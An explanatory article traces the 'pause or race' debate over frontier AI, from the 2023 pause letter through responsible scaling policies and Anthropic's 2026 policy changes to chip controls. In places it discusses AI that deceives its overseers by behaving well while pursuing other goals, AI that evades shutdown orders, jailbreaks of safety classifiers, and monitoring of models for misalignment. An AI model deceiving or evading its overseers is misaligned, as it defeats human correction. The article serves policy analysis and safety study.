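# Pause or race: the two-way framing of AI development and the alternatives to it

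## The 2023 pause letter and the choice between halting and racing

"Pause or race" is shorthand for a dispute over how fast companies and governments should build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. In a pause, developers stop training more capable frontier models for a set time or until they meet some condition, though existing models can stay in use. In a race, developers build AI as fast as possible because a rival company or country might get there first. The dispute became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI labs to suspend their most ambitious training runs. In much of the debate that followed, people treated halting and racing as the only options. Researchers and companies have since proposed others, such as promises to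 stop only if a model fails a safety test, or limits on the chips used to train AI.

### What the institute asked for

In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and to include "all key actors." If the labs could not arrange this quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The institute also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm that AI causes, and public funding for safety research.

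The letter asked for less than many headlines suggested. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), FLI explained that it did not want to stop AI research in general or the use of systems already on the market, and that only a very small pool of developers could train anything larger than GPT-4. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT4." FLI's answer was to use the total computation in a training run, which it considered a fair proxy for a model's power, so that a pause could cover every run above some threshold.

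FLI also expected the objection that rivals would catch up. It replied that six months was too short for that, and that nobody wins by launching a system that might be uncontrollable. It thought the companies might welcome a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue, which a public commitment by all of them would relieve. The first reply involves a trade-off, because a shorter pause makes joining less risky for a lab but leaves less time for safety work. FLI conceded that the governance measures would take longer than six months. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and the best-known scientist to sign, also said at the launch that six months would not be enough, "but we have to start somewhere," according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023).

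For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 of the letter's early signatories, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. The signatories wanted to make regulators and the public pay attention, and to give companies what one of them called "cover" for being cautious. The sample is small and includes only signatories who chose to answer, but it suggests that many of these experts meant their signatures as a warning, while most critics responded to the letter as a policy proposal.

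The letter failed as a policy. Six months later, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) reported more than 30,000 signatures, a tougher draft of the European Union's AI law, and hearings in the US Congress, but no pause. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a signatory, complained that there had been much talk and no new laws. The institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, said that companies acknowledged the potential need for a pause but would not or could not say when or how a slowdown might happen. He added that political leaders lacked the legal and technical means to stop development if it became dangerous.

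### Replies from both sides

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had worked on the dangers of advanced AI for two decades, refused to sign because he thought FLI was asking for too little. Writing in TIME on March 29, he granted that six months would be better than nothing. But he expected that building a smarter-than-human AI under anything like current conditions would kill everyone, and thought that making one safe could easily take 30 years or more. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. States would cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lower the cap as algorithms became more efficient, and track every GPU (the type of chip used for training) sold. They would also have to be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear retaliation. In a note added two days later, Yudkowsky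 denied proposing a nuclear first strike and said he did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

Yudkowsky also wrote that many researchers at the labs believed they were heading for catastrophe but kept working because they thought others would go on even if they quit. He saw this as a collective action problem, which individuals cannot solve by acting alone, and concluded that outsiders had to step in.

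Andrew Ng, the founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought any such pause would be a mistake. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause* (2023), the transcript of a public conversation in April, LeCun called a delay in research "a new wave of obscurantism." He argued that regulators should deal with products and leave research and development alone. But he also described OpenAI's work on GPT-4 as product development, so his position was closer to FLI's than his remark about obscurantism suggests. They still differed over timing, since LeCun wanted regulators to act when a product reaches the public and does harm in a small trial, whereas FLI wanted to act before anyone had trained the model.

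Ng's *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism* (2023) raised more practical objections. It argued that competing labs will not stop unless governments force them to, which would be worse for innovation, and that a six-month gap in a journey of decades would achieve little. The second claim depends on Ng's forecast that human-level AI was another 30 or 50 years away, since half a year matters much more if the journey is short. Ng also rejected FLI's favorite precedent, the 1975 Asilomar conference, at which biologists who had halted some experiments on recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them. Ng said the biologists were right to halt because nobody can recall an escaped pathogen, whereas a government can order a company to shut down its servers. Someone who believes that an advanced AI could evade such an order will still find the precedent apt.

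Other critics did not object to caution but thought that FLI had picked the wrong dangers. FLI had cited a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots," and its four listed authors promptly objected. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of FLI's recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media, but argued that talk of powerful digital minds drew attention away from harm already under way: exploited workers, data taken without consent, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few companies. They wanted laws that force companies to disclose their training data and model designs and hold them responsible for what their products do. They also rejected the terms of the debate, writing that the current race is a series of decisions that companies make for profit and that regulation can change, rather than a fixed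 path on which people can choose only how fast to run.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reached a similar conclusion for different reasons in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They pointed out that a pause on new models does nothing about the ones already in use. The news site CNET, for example, had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial articles and later found errors in 41 of them. They also doubted that anyone could contain the technology, because language models cost far less to build than nuclear weapons, the know-how had spread, and a compressed model in the same class as GPT-3 already ran on a laptop. They preferred product safety and consumer protection law, applied separately to search, medicine and other uses. Their point about laptops is a strong argument against trying to contain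 existing models, but a weaker one against FLI's request, which concerned the few developers able to train something beyond GPT-4.

The R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause* focused on the harm a pause would do. It was written by Brent Orrell, Adam Thierer and Chris Meserole, three policy analysts who had just served on a US Chamber of Commerce commission on AI. They feared a pause would delay advances in detecting strokes and cancers early and in making energy cheaper. They argued that civil rights law, consumer protection and product recalls already applied to AI, and that courts and agencies could develop new tools as actual problems arose. They also warned that a "unilateral halt" would erode the advantages of liberal democracies over China. FLI had not proposed a unilateral halt, but a voluntary pause would have amounted to one if only Western labs had observed it.

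### The inference from "no pause" to "race"

Some replies went further than rejecting the pause. Fortune's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023) quoted the technology investor Daniel Petre, who asked whether anyone believed that China or Russia would stop if the American companies did. The same article described an argument by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank: because China might pull ahead, the United States should speed up its AI development instead of pausing it. The reasoning has this shape:

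1. Either we pause or we race.
2. A pause is impossible.
3. So we race.

Logicians call this form a disjunctive syllogism. It is valid, so if both premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The weak point is the first premise, which is a false dilemma because it presents two options as the only ones when others exist. Developers must either pause or not pause, but they can decline to pause without racing. A lab does this when it keeps training new models but waits for the results of safety tests before each larger one. Showing that a pause is impossible therefore proves only that development will continue, not how fast or under what conditions.

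Not everyone who opposed the pause argued this way. Ng favored more safety research, auditing and gradual release, and Narayanan and Kapoor favored product law. But none of these measures by itself limits how fast labs train frontier models. The belief that a race is unavoidable persisted after the letter. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) disputes that belief and concludes that so far only Washington, not Beijing, appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence.

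The second premise also has a problem, because "pause" referred to quite different proposals in 2023, and a reason to think one of them impossible may not apply to another.

| Version of a "pause" | Who stops | For how long | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request by the Future of Life Institute | All labs able to train beyond GPT-4 | At least six months | Training above that level |
| Yudkowsky's demand in TIME | Every country, including militaries | Indefinitely | Large training runs and GPU clusters |
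| The halt that the R Street Institute commentary opposed | One side alone | Six months | Research and deployment |
| The stop LeCun accepted in *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause* | The maker of a harmful product | Not specified | Deployment of that product |

FLI combined two kinds of pause. Its main request had a fixed minimum term, after which training could resume. But it also wrote that labs should develop powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, a condition that might take two months or twenty years to satisfy. Writers soon began to distinguish the two kinds, as in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a survey of a debate held that September.

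### Pausing alone and pausing together

A simple game shows why it matters so much who stops. Suppose two developers, or two countries, each choose either to hold back or to advance. The scores below are made up for illustration, and a higher score is better for that player.

| What happens | Your score in a prisoner's dilemma | Your score in an assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
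| Both advance | 1 | 1 |
| You hold back alone | 0 | 0 |
| You advance alone | 4 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, you score higher by advancing, whatever your rival does. If the rival holds back, you score 4 by advancing and 3 by holding back. If the rival advances, you score 1 by advancing and 0 by holding back. The rival reasons in the same way, so both advance and score 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would have scored by both holding back.

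The assurance game differs only in that advancing alone is worth 2 instead of 4, perhaps because a reckless winner suffers from the accident too. The best reply to a rival who holds back is then to hold back, since 3 beats 2. Mutual restraint is stable, meaning that neither side gains by breaking it. But a mutual race is stable too, because neither side wants to hold back alone. Which of the two happens depends on trust. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back scores 3*p* on average and advancing scores 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Holding back is better when *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, advancing scores 3*p* + 1, which is always more than 3*p*, so trust alone is never enough. But if an agreement penalizes advancing alone by 2 points, the 4 becomes a 2 and the prisoner's dilemma turns into the assurance game.

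Petre's question about China concerns the third row of the table. Holding back alone scores 0 in both games, the worst result available, so the objection to pausing alone is sound. It does not apply to the first row, where both sides hold back and both do better than in a race, but it does show that a joint pause needs some way to keep either side from pausing alone. Orrell, Thierer and Meserole made a better argument against a joint pause in the same commentary. They recalled that the Soviet Union ignored a treaty against biological weapons and raced ahead with developing them. The difficulty is verifying that each side keeps the agreement. If nobody can verify a joint pause, one side may end up pausing alone without knowing it.

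People disagree about which game the real contest resembles. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) presents the case for racing in its most reasonable form. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance that building superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, ends in loss of control, and a 20 percent chance that China builds one if the United States does not. If it also considers Chinese supremacy no better than extinction, it will build despite knowing the danger. The paper replies that racing makes sense only if superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage, and that this same assumption implies higher risks of preemptive war, loss of control and the collapse of democratic checks at home. It argues that, given those risks, both countries would prefer that neither build it, which makes the contest an assurance game (the paper calls it a trust dilemma).

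Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that whether states pause or race depends on their circumstances. In their model, two states each choose between pausing and racing, with an assumed 15 percent risk of catastrophe if they race. Both pause out of self-interest if they fear losing control of the technology enough, but both race if they fear a rival's victory more, and the temptation to race is greatest when they are nearly level. The intermediate cases are an assurance game and one in which the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited, but they believe it is growing, and cite expert statements and opinion polls as evidence that people take the danger more seriously. Polls are at best indirect evidence of how a government would weigh catastrophe against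 defeat. Two of the paper's seven authors, including Aguirre, work at FLI.

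## Conditional pauses and company scaling policies, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate about pausing advanced AI on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to work out how to do the most good. The participants all thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what a pause was, whether one was possible, and whether it would help. That same month, two organizations published a more limited idea, the conditional pause, in which a company promises to stop if its models become dangerous before it can make them safe.

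### The September 2023 debate

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, sorted the contributions into five positions. Nobody defended a simple six-month pause, although many participants had signed the letter asking for one. Most people expected the labs to take longer than that to prepare their next big training run anyway.

A surgical pause would come later, just before AI becomes dangerous, when safety researchers have more capable models to study. It would last only as long as the lead over less careful rivals. If China is two years behind, the West can stop for slightly less than two years. A single leading lab could in theory do this alone, but it might not know how close the danger is or how long its lead is.

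The policy researcher David Manheim favored a regulatory pause that would last until governments had set up an agency to examine frontier models, much as the US Food and Drug Administration examines medicines. A total stop appeals to people who expect an advanced AI to deceive its examiners. In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, Rob Bensinger (2023) wanted a long halt to large training runs under a multilateral agreement. He argued that nobody knows how to make smarter-than-human systems reliable and that there will be little time to learn once they exist.

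The fifth position was not to pause at all. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose argued that alignment research (the work of making AI systems do what people intend) depends on trying ideas, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. She said a pause would confine researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4. As evidence of what a pause would do, she pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose system to study and, in her view, their theories were of little help and sometimes misleading. She also expected any realistic pause to leave out some countries, which would attract the least cautious researchers and try to leap ahead.

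She was optimistic partly because GPT-4 already behaved well. Other participants replied that good behavior proves little, because a model can say agreeable things to the people who control it while pursuing different goals. The debate did not settle the disagreement.

Manheim objected that Belrose had attacked something nobody proposed. He wanted governments to start monitoring computing power and enforcing existing law, then negotiate an agreement restricting dangerous systems until their makers could show they were safe. He did not want a few countries to stop for a while and then carry on as before. He agreed that nobody could monitor or enforce an immediate pause. Belrose answered that calling a national pause a "stop-gap" does not ensure that the global agreement will follow. In a retrospective that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Manheim wrote that many opponents "were opposed to something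 different than what supporters were interested in suggesting."

Manheim was right about the proposal, but Belrose had reason to judge it by what governments would probably do with it. The same misunderstanding appears in Alexander's later satire *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, in which a supporter keeps suggesting a bilateral agreement with China while the opponent keeps refuting a unilateral pause. Anton Leicht's *Press Play To Continue* later shares Belrose's worry, arguing that even people who care only about catastrophic risk should oppose a pause because its most likely forms would set safety back.

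Much of the disagreement was about forecasts. Belrose put the risk of existential catastrophe from failed alignment at 1 or 2 percent, and the chance that a working global ban would bring tyranny at 30 to 40 percent. Given those estimates, she would oppose even a perfectly enforced pause. Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, put the risk of misaligned AI running the world at 10 to 90 percent if developers built such systems soon. He would have paused at once if the decision had been his.

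### Compute overhang

One argument against pausing applies even if every country joins in. Compute overhang is computing power that builds up during a pause and could cause a sudden jump when it ends. The argument goes like this:

1. AI improves because researchers find better algorithms and because chips get faster and cheaper.
2. A pause on large training runs slows work on algorithms a little but does not slow the chips.
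3. The computing power that a given budget can buy therefore keeps growing while nobody uses it to train larger models.
4. When the pause ends, developers use all of it at once, and capabilities jump instead of rising gradually.
5. A jump is more dangerous than a gradual rise, because people get less practice at finding and fixing problems in slightly weaker systems.

Belrose assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would keep doubling every 2.5 years, as it had between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 16 in ten years and 256 in twenty, but by only about 15 percent in six months. Cheaper chips therefore make overhang a serious objection to a long pause but a weak one to a short pause, although developers could enlarge the jump after a pause by stockpiling chips.

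Governments could choose differently at step 2. Karnofsky's ideal pause would also stop companies from building more of the hardware most useful for large training runs. Belrose thought this would be much harder politically, since people also use these chips for games and scientific work. Step 4 assumes that the pause ends abruptly, but governments could raise the limit on training runs in stages. Belrose replied that the permitted computing power would still grow faster than it would have without a pause, and that politicians would probably lift the limit hastily.

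Even if all five steps hold, it doesn't follow that a pause does more harm than good. Progress might catch up only partly, so that powerful AI still arrives later than it would have without the pause. Safety researchers would then have more time in total but less time to experiment on powerful models. People who share Belrose's low opinion of theoretical work will think this is a bad trade-off, but the extra years may be worth a moderate jump to those who think the world is badly unprepared.

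Overhang also makes a long pause harder to end. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett (2023) observed that moratoriums on technologies tend either to end quickly, like the voluntary halt to recombinant DNA research in 1974, or to become indefinite bans. The longer an AI pause lasts, the larger the jump in capabilities people expect when it ends, and the more reason they have to extend it. A developer who stops briefly after each modest advance accumulates far less unused computing power, which is one attraction of a conditional pause.

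### How a responsible scaling policy works

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first responsible scaling policy (RSP) on September 19, 2023. A week later ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models and is now called METR, described the general idea for other labs to adopt. An RSP sets a capability threshold, a test of whether a model has reached it, and a safeguard the company must have in place by then, and it requires the company to stop if the safeguard is missing. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky stated the general rule that if a model can do X, the company must have safeguard Y in place, and must delay development or release until it does.

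Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 8, 2026), for example, includes a threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use such weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

If science graduates in a trial get much further in planning such a weapon with a new model than with the internet alone, the model has reached the threshold. The developer then needs a strong argument that neither users nor people who steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. To support this argument, the developer can point to classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) and to security measures against opportunistic theft. It can also pay outsiders to look for jailbreaks,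 which are ways of tricking the model into ignoring its restrictions.

Suppose one of those outsiders finds a jailbreak that works every time. The argument fails, so under a strict if-then commitment the developer withholds the model. It repairs the classifiers, invites the outsiders to try again, and releases the model only when they can no longer reliably get past the classifiers. If the danger were theft of the weights, withholding the model from customers would not be enough, and the developer might have to stop training until it had better security.

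Much depends on the quality of the tests, because a poor test may miss an ability that a model has. In the public history of its policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its early evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company also finished one round of tests three days late, and had not designed the tests in one area to establish the safety margin its policy required. It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal. In its 2024 revision, it lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval led to rushed work.

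### "Pauses done right" or permission to race

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, gave the best-known defense of conditional pauses in an October 2023 post about responsible scaling policies (RSPs), *RSPs are pauses done right*. He argued that a demand to pause is incomplete unless it specifies what would allow work to resume, and that a good scaling policy sets those conditions in advance. He also argued that a company can more easily agree to stop later, if evidence of danger appears, than to stop immediately.

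Karnofsky supported the policies as a compromise. He argued that people who think the dangers are remote can still promise to stop if they appear, so the policies could attract much broader support than an immediate pause. He warned that governments might mistake company policies for a sufficient answer, and thought regulation would be necessary and should almost certainly be stricter. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

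Simeon Campos, who works on AI risk management, replied in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023). He argued that companies in established industries first decide how much risk is acceptable and then show that they stay below that level. The scaling policies contained no such figure, and Campos thought their name misleadingly suggested that continued scaling was responsible.

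Leahy and Gabe, of the AI company Conjecture, believed that all progress toward human-level AI should stop. They accused supporters of scaling policies of dishonesty because they believed that many safety researchers privately agreed with them but endorsed the policies in public to keep their influence. They argued that this gave politicians the impression that AI development could continue acceptably and that people calling for a stop were extremists. They thought ARC Evals reinforced that impression by describing its proposal as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing.

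A commenter answered that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15. The accusation also does not fit Karnofsky, who openly said he preferred a pause. But the critics also complained that the policies would serve as cover for continued racing. Whether they would depended on what companies did when their promises became hard to keep.

### Anthropic drops its promise to stop alone

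In its original policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outpaced its safety procedures. The promise did not depend on what other companies did. When Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, it made the tests and thresholds more flexible but kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

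In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and was more subjective than it would have liked. Two weeks later, on February 24, it replaced its scaling policy.

In version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic separated what it plans to do alone from what it recommends to the industry, and said of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid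 slowing development* reported that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

An appendix specifies when Anthropic will still delay. It applies to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promised before 2026 | What it promises in version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | To stop if safeguards are inadequate | To delay until it has a strong safety argument or loses its lead |
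| All close competitors can show strong safety | To stop if safeguards are inadequate | To delay until it matches them |
| Close competitors are careless | To stop if safeguards are inadequate | No promise to delay |

The promise for a company with a clear lead resembles the surgical pause of the 2023 debate. But Anthropic makes no promise for the situation in the bottom row, which is what most people mean by a race. Its reasoning has some force, since holding back alone is the worst outcome in both games described earlier. But if every company waits for the others, the result is the mutual race of the assurance game. Some company has to hold back first to break that deadlock, and the old promise could have helped.

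Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Any company has that freedom, but outsiders cannot rely on it as they could on a commitment. In the two-part commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He also thought that Anthropic had earlier altered some requirements when they became inconvenient. The benefits he counted were stronger safeguards against misuse, similar frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and state laws in California and New York that built on the idea.

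The new policy relies more on disclosure, which makes the reasoning behind a race easier to inspect but does not stop the race. Anthropic committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months and to seeking outside reviews. It may now justify going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, and Anthropic must describe what it has done to encourage regulation.

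### The research threshold in 2026

AI that speeds up AI research soon tested the policy. Under version 3.4, Anthropic counts the threshold for this capability as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress. Automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the doubling must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

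Anthropic defines a doubled rate of progress as two years of normal progress in one. In its example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold overall gain. Doubling that rate means an 81-fold gain in one year, rather than 18-fold, because the gains from the two years multiply (9 × 9).

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered both this threshold and the danger that its models might act against their developers' wishes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that danger for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess in October was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"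 and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed. The review was fairly brief and drew only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but made no redactions. If limited capability is the main protection, faster progress weakens it, which makes the research threshold more important.

Anthropic had reported in August that progress was speeding up by less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures, although most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned toward thinking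 the threshold had not been crossed. When an estimate is this close to the threshold of 2, whether the commitment applies depends heavily on the judgment of whoever does the measuring.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released the same day, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. The reason is understandable, but it means competition also limits how well outsiders can check a safety commitment.

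On November 10 Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner quotes the company as basing this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress," not on its current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold by itself. Acting on a forecast is sensible in principle, because the research behind faster progress is already over by the time benchmarks show it. But Anthropic did not say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected.

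Meeting the threshold did not trigger a pause. Under its own plan, Anthropic must pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behavior by staff or models. It must also run systematic alignment assessments, improve its search for jailbreaks and submit its findings to outside review. Under the more demanding industry-wide recommendation, developers should make a strong argument that even state-backed attackers and company insiders could not use the models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models themselves are unlikely to cause one. Without such an argument, Anthropic would have to delay only if it had clear evidence that it was in the lead, or strong evidence that all its close competitors could make the argument. In the November filing, Anthropic told investors it was still "evaluating the implications."

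## Controlling chips and changing the order of inventions

A company can rewrite its own policy, as Anthropic did in 2026. Governments could instead act on compute, the chips and computing work that developers use to train and run AI. Every frontier developer needs compute and cannot easily hide it. Compute governance means steering AI development by tracking, limiting or allocating compute. One government can use it to hold back a rival, or two can use it to slow down together.

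### Why governments can control compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to govern than the other technical inputs to AI, data and algorithms, which are easy to copy. It gives four reasons. Large training runs often need thousands of specialized chips in data centers that draw a lot of power, so outsiders can detect them. Chips are physical, so a supplier can refuse to hand them over. Officials can count chips and measure the work they do. A few companies dominate the key steps in making them.

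People usually measure a training run by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, that its chips perform. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. If an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, one chip would need almost 800 years to reach the threshold, and 10,000 chips would need about a month. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *What role can compute play in AI governance* treats such a threshold as a proxy, a way to pick out the models that deserve extra testing in advance.

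Sastry and colleagues describe three uses of compute governance. Visibility means knowing who trains what. Cloud providers could report large training runs, for example, and an international registry could record who owns each chip. Enforcement means being able to stop a run, perhaps by limiting how many chips can link together or by requiring several parties to approve it. Allocation means deciding who gets compute and for what purpose. A government could give more to safety research, or slow the overall pace of AI development by supplying less to everyone. The 19 co-authors disagree about which of these measures are desirable. They warn that careless controls could expose trade secrets, invade privacy and concentrate power, and they advise governments to exempt small-scale computing.

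The United States already restricts compute to hold back a competitor. Its export controls limited shipments of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still remotely use such chips located in other countries. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 targets this remote use. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China. It also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned buyers. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, says it is meant to keep companies from getting around existing restrictions. By itself the rule is a racing measure, because it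 slows Chinese developers without slowing American ones. But an agreement to slow down would need similar records of where the chips are and who uses them.

### Better algorithms erode a fixed limit

The main technical objection to a compute threshold is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit Yudkowsky co-founded, took this into account when it drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

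They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate it falls a hundredfold in a little over four years. A training run too small to need approval could then produce a model as capable as one that the treaty would have banned at the start. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required computation by a factor of 7.2. If AI systems speed up AI research, the required computation could fall faster than it has in the past.

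Governments could keep lowering the threshold, but they would eventually have to monitor ordinary consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it were possible. They propose restricting the research instead. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it, so governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but see no other way to prevent superintelligence from arriving too early.

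People also argued about this after the AI Futures Project announced a rival plan in July 2026. One commenter wanted penalties for researchers who spread new ideas, since a published algorithm might make dangerous AI possible on modest hardware. One of the plan's authors replied that such limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter said that most algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If so, limiting chips would slow that progress too, and a threshold would still lose its effect, but more slowly than the past trend implies.

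### Making a shared pause checkable

In the two-player game described earlier, a joint pause is risky because one side may keep going in secret. Inspectors could check for this by tracking compute. They would need to confirm that declared data centers are doing what their owners report, that the reports include every large job, and that the declarations include every large data center.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) identifies ten ways to look for violations. A country can use some of them without its rival's permission, for example by studying satellite images or looking for unusual power consumption. Others require the rival to admit inspectors, and some require both sides to agree on special features in the chips.

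Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how the AI Futures Project would combine such methods:

1. The United States and China jointly oversee the few factories that can make advanced AI chips, and the factories sell only to licensed customers.
2. They trace existing chips through sales records and look for data centers, which are hard to hide because of their size and power use.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centers, where each side's auditors can inspect the other's equipment.

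The group estimates that this would account for 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a country using the missing 1.5 percent for a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The monitoring equipment would take another one or two years to develop. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges substantial uncertainty about covert projects and says that team members had different intuitions about them. The estimate of a decade also depends on the algorithms, because the hidden chips become more useful if training needs much less compute.

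### A long halt or a controlled climb

The MIRI draft and Plan A both rely on a deal between the United States and China, and both count chips, but they use the time gained differently. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A through a year-by-year story. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the group. In the story, the American government makes only good decisions, while China behaves as the group thinks it really would.

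| | MIRI's draft agreement | AI 2040: Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | A halt that could last decades | A deal in 2029, a pause from 2035 and a restart in 2040 |
| Training | Banned above 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed in audited data centers, up to a ceiling that both countries raise together |
| Chips | No more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites | Nearly all chips in jointly audited data centers, with many more built |
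| Research | Restrictions on work that leads toward superintelligence | Frontier companies publish their algorithms |
| Condition for going further | Evidence that alignment methods work, and strong controls on misuse | Confidence that AI systems are fully aligned |

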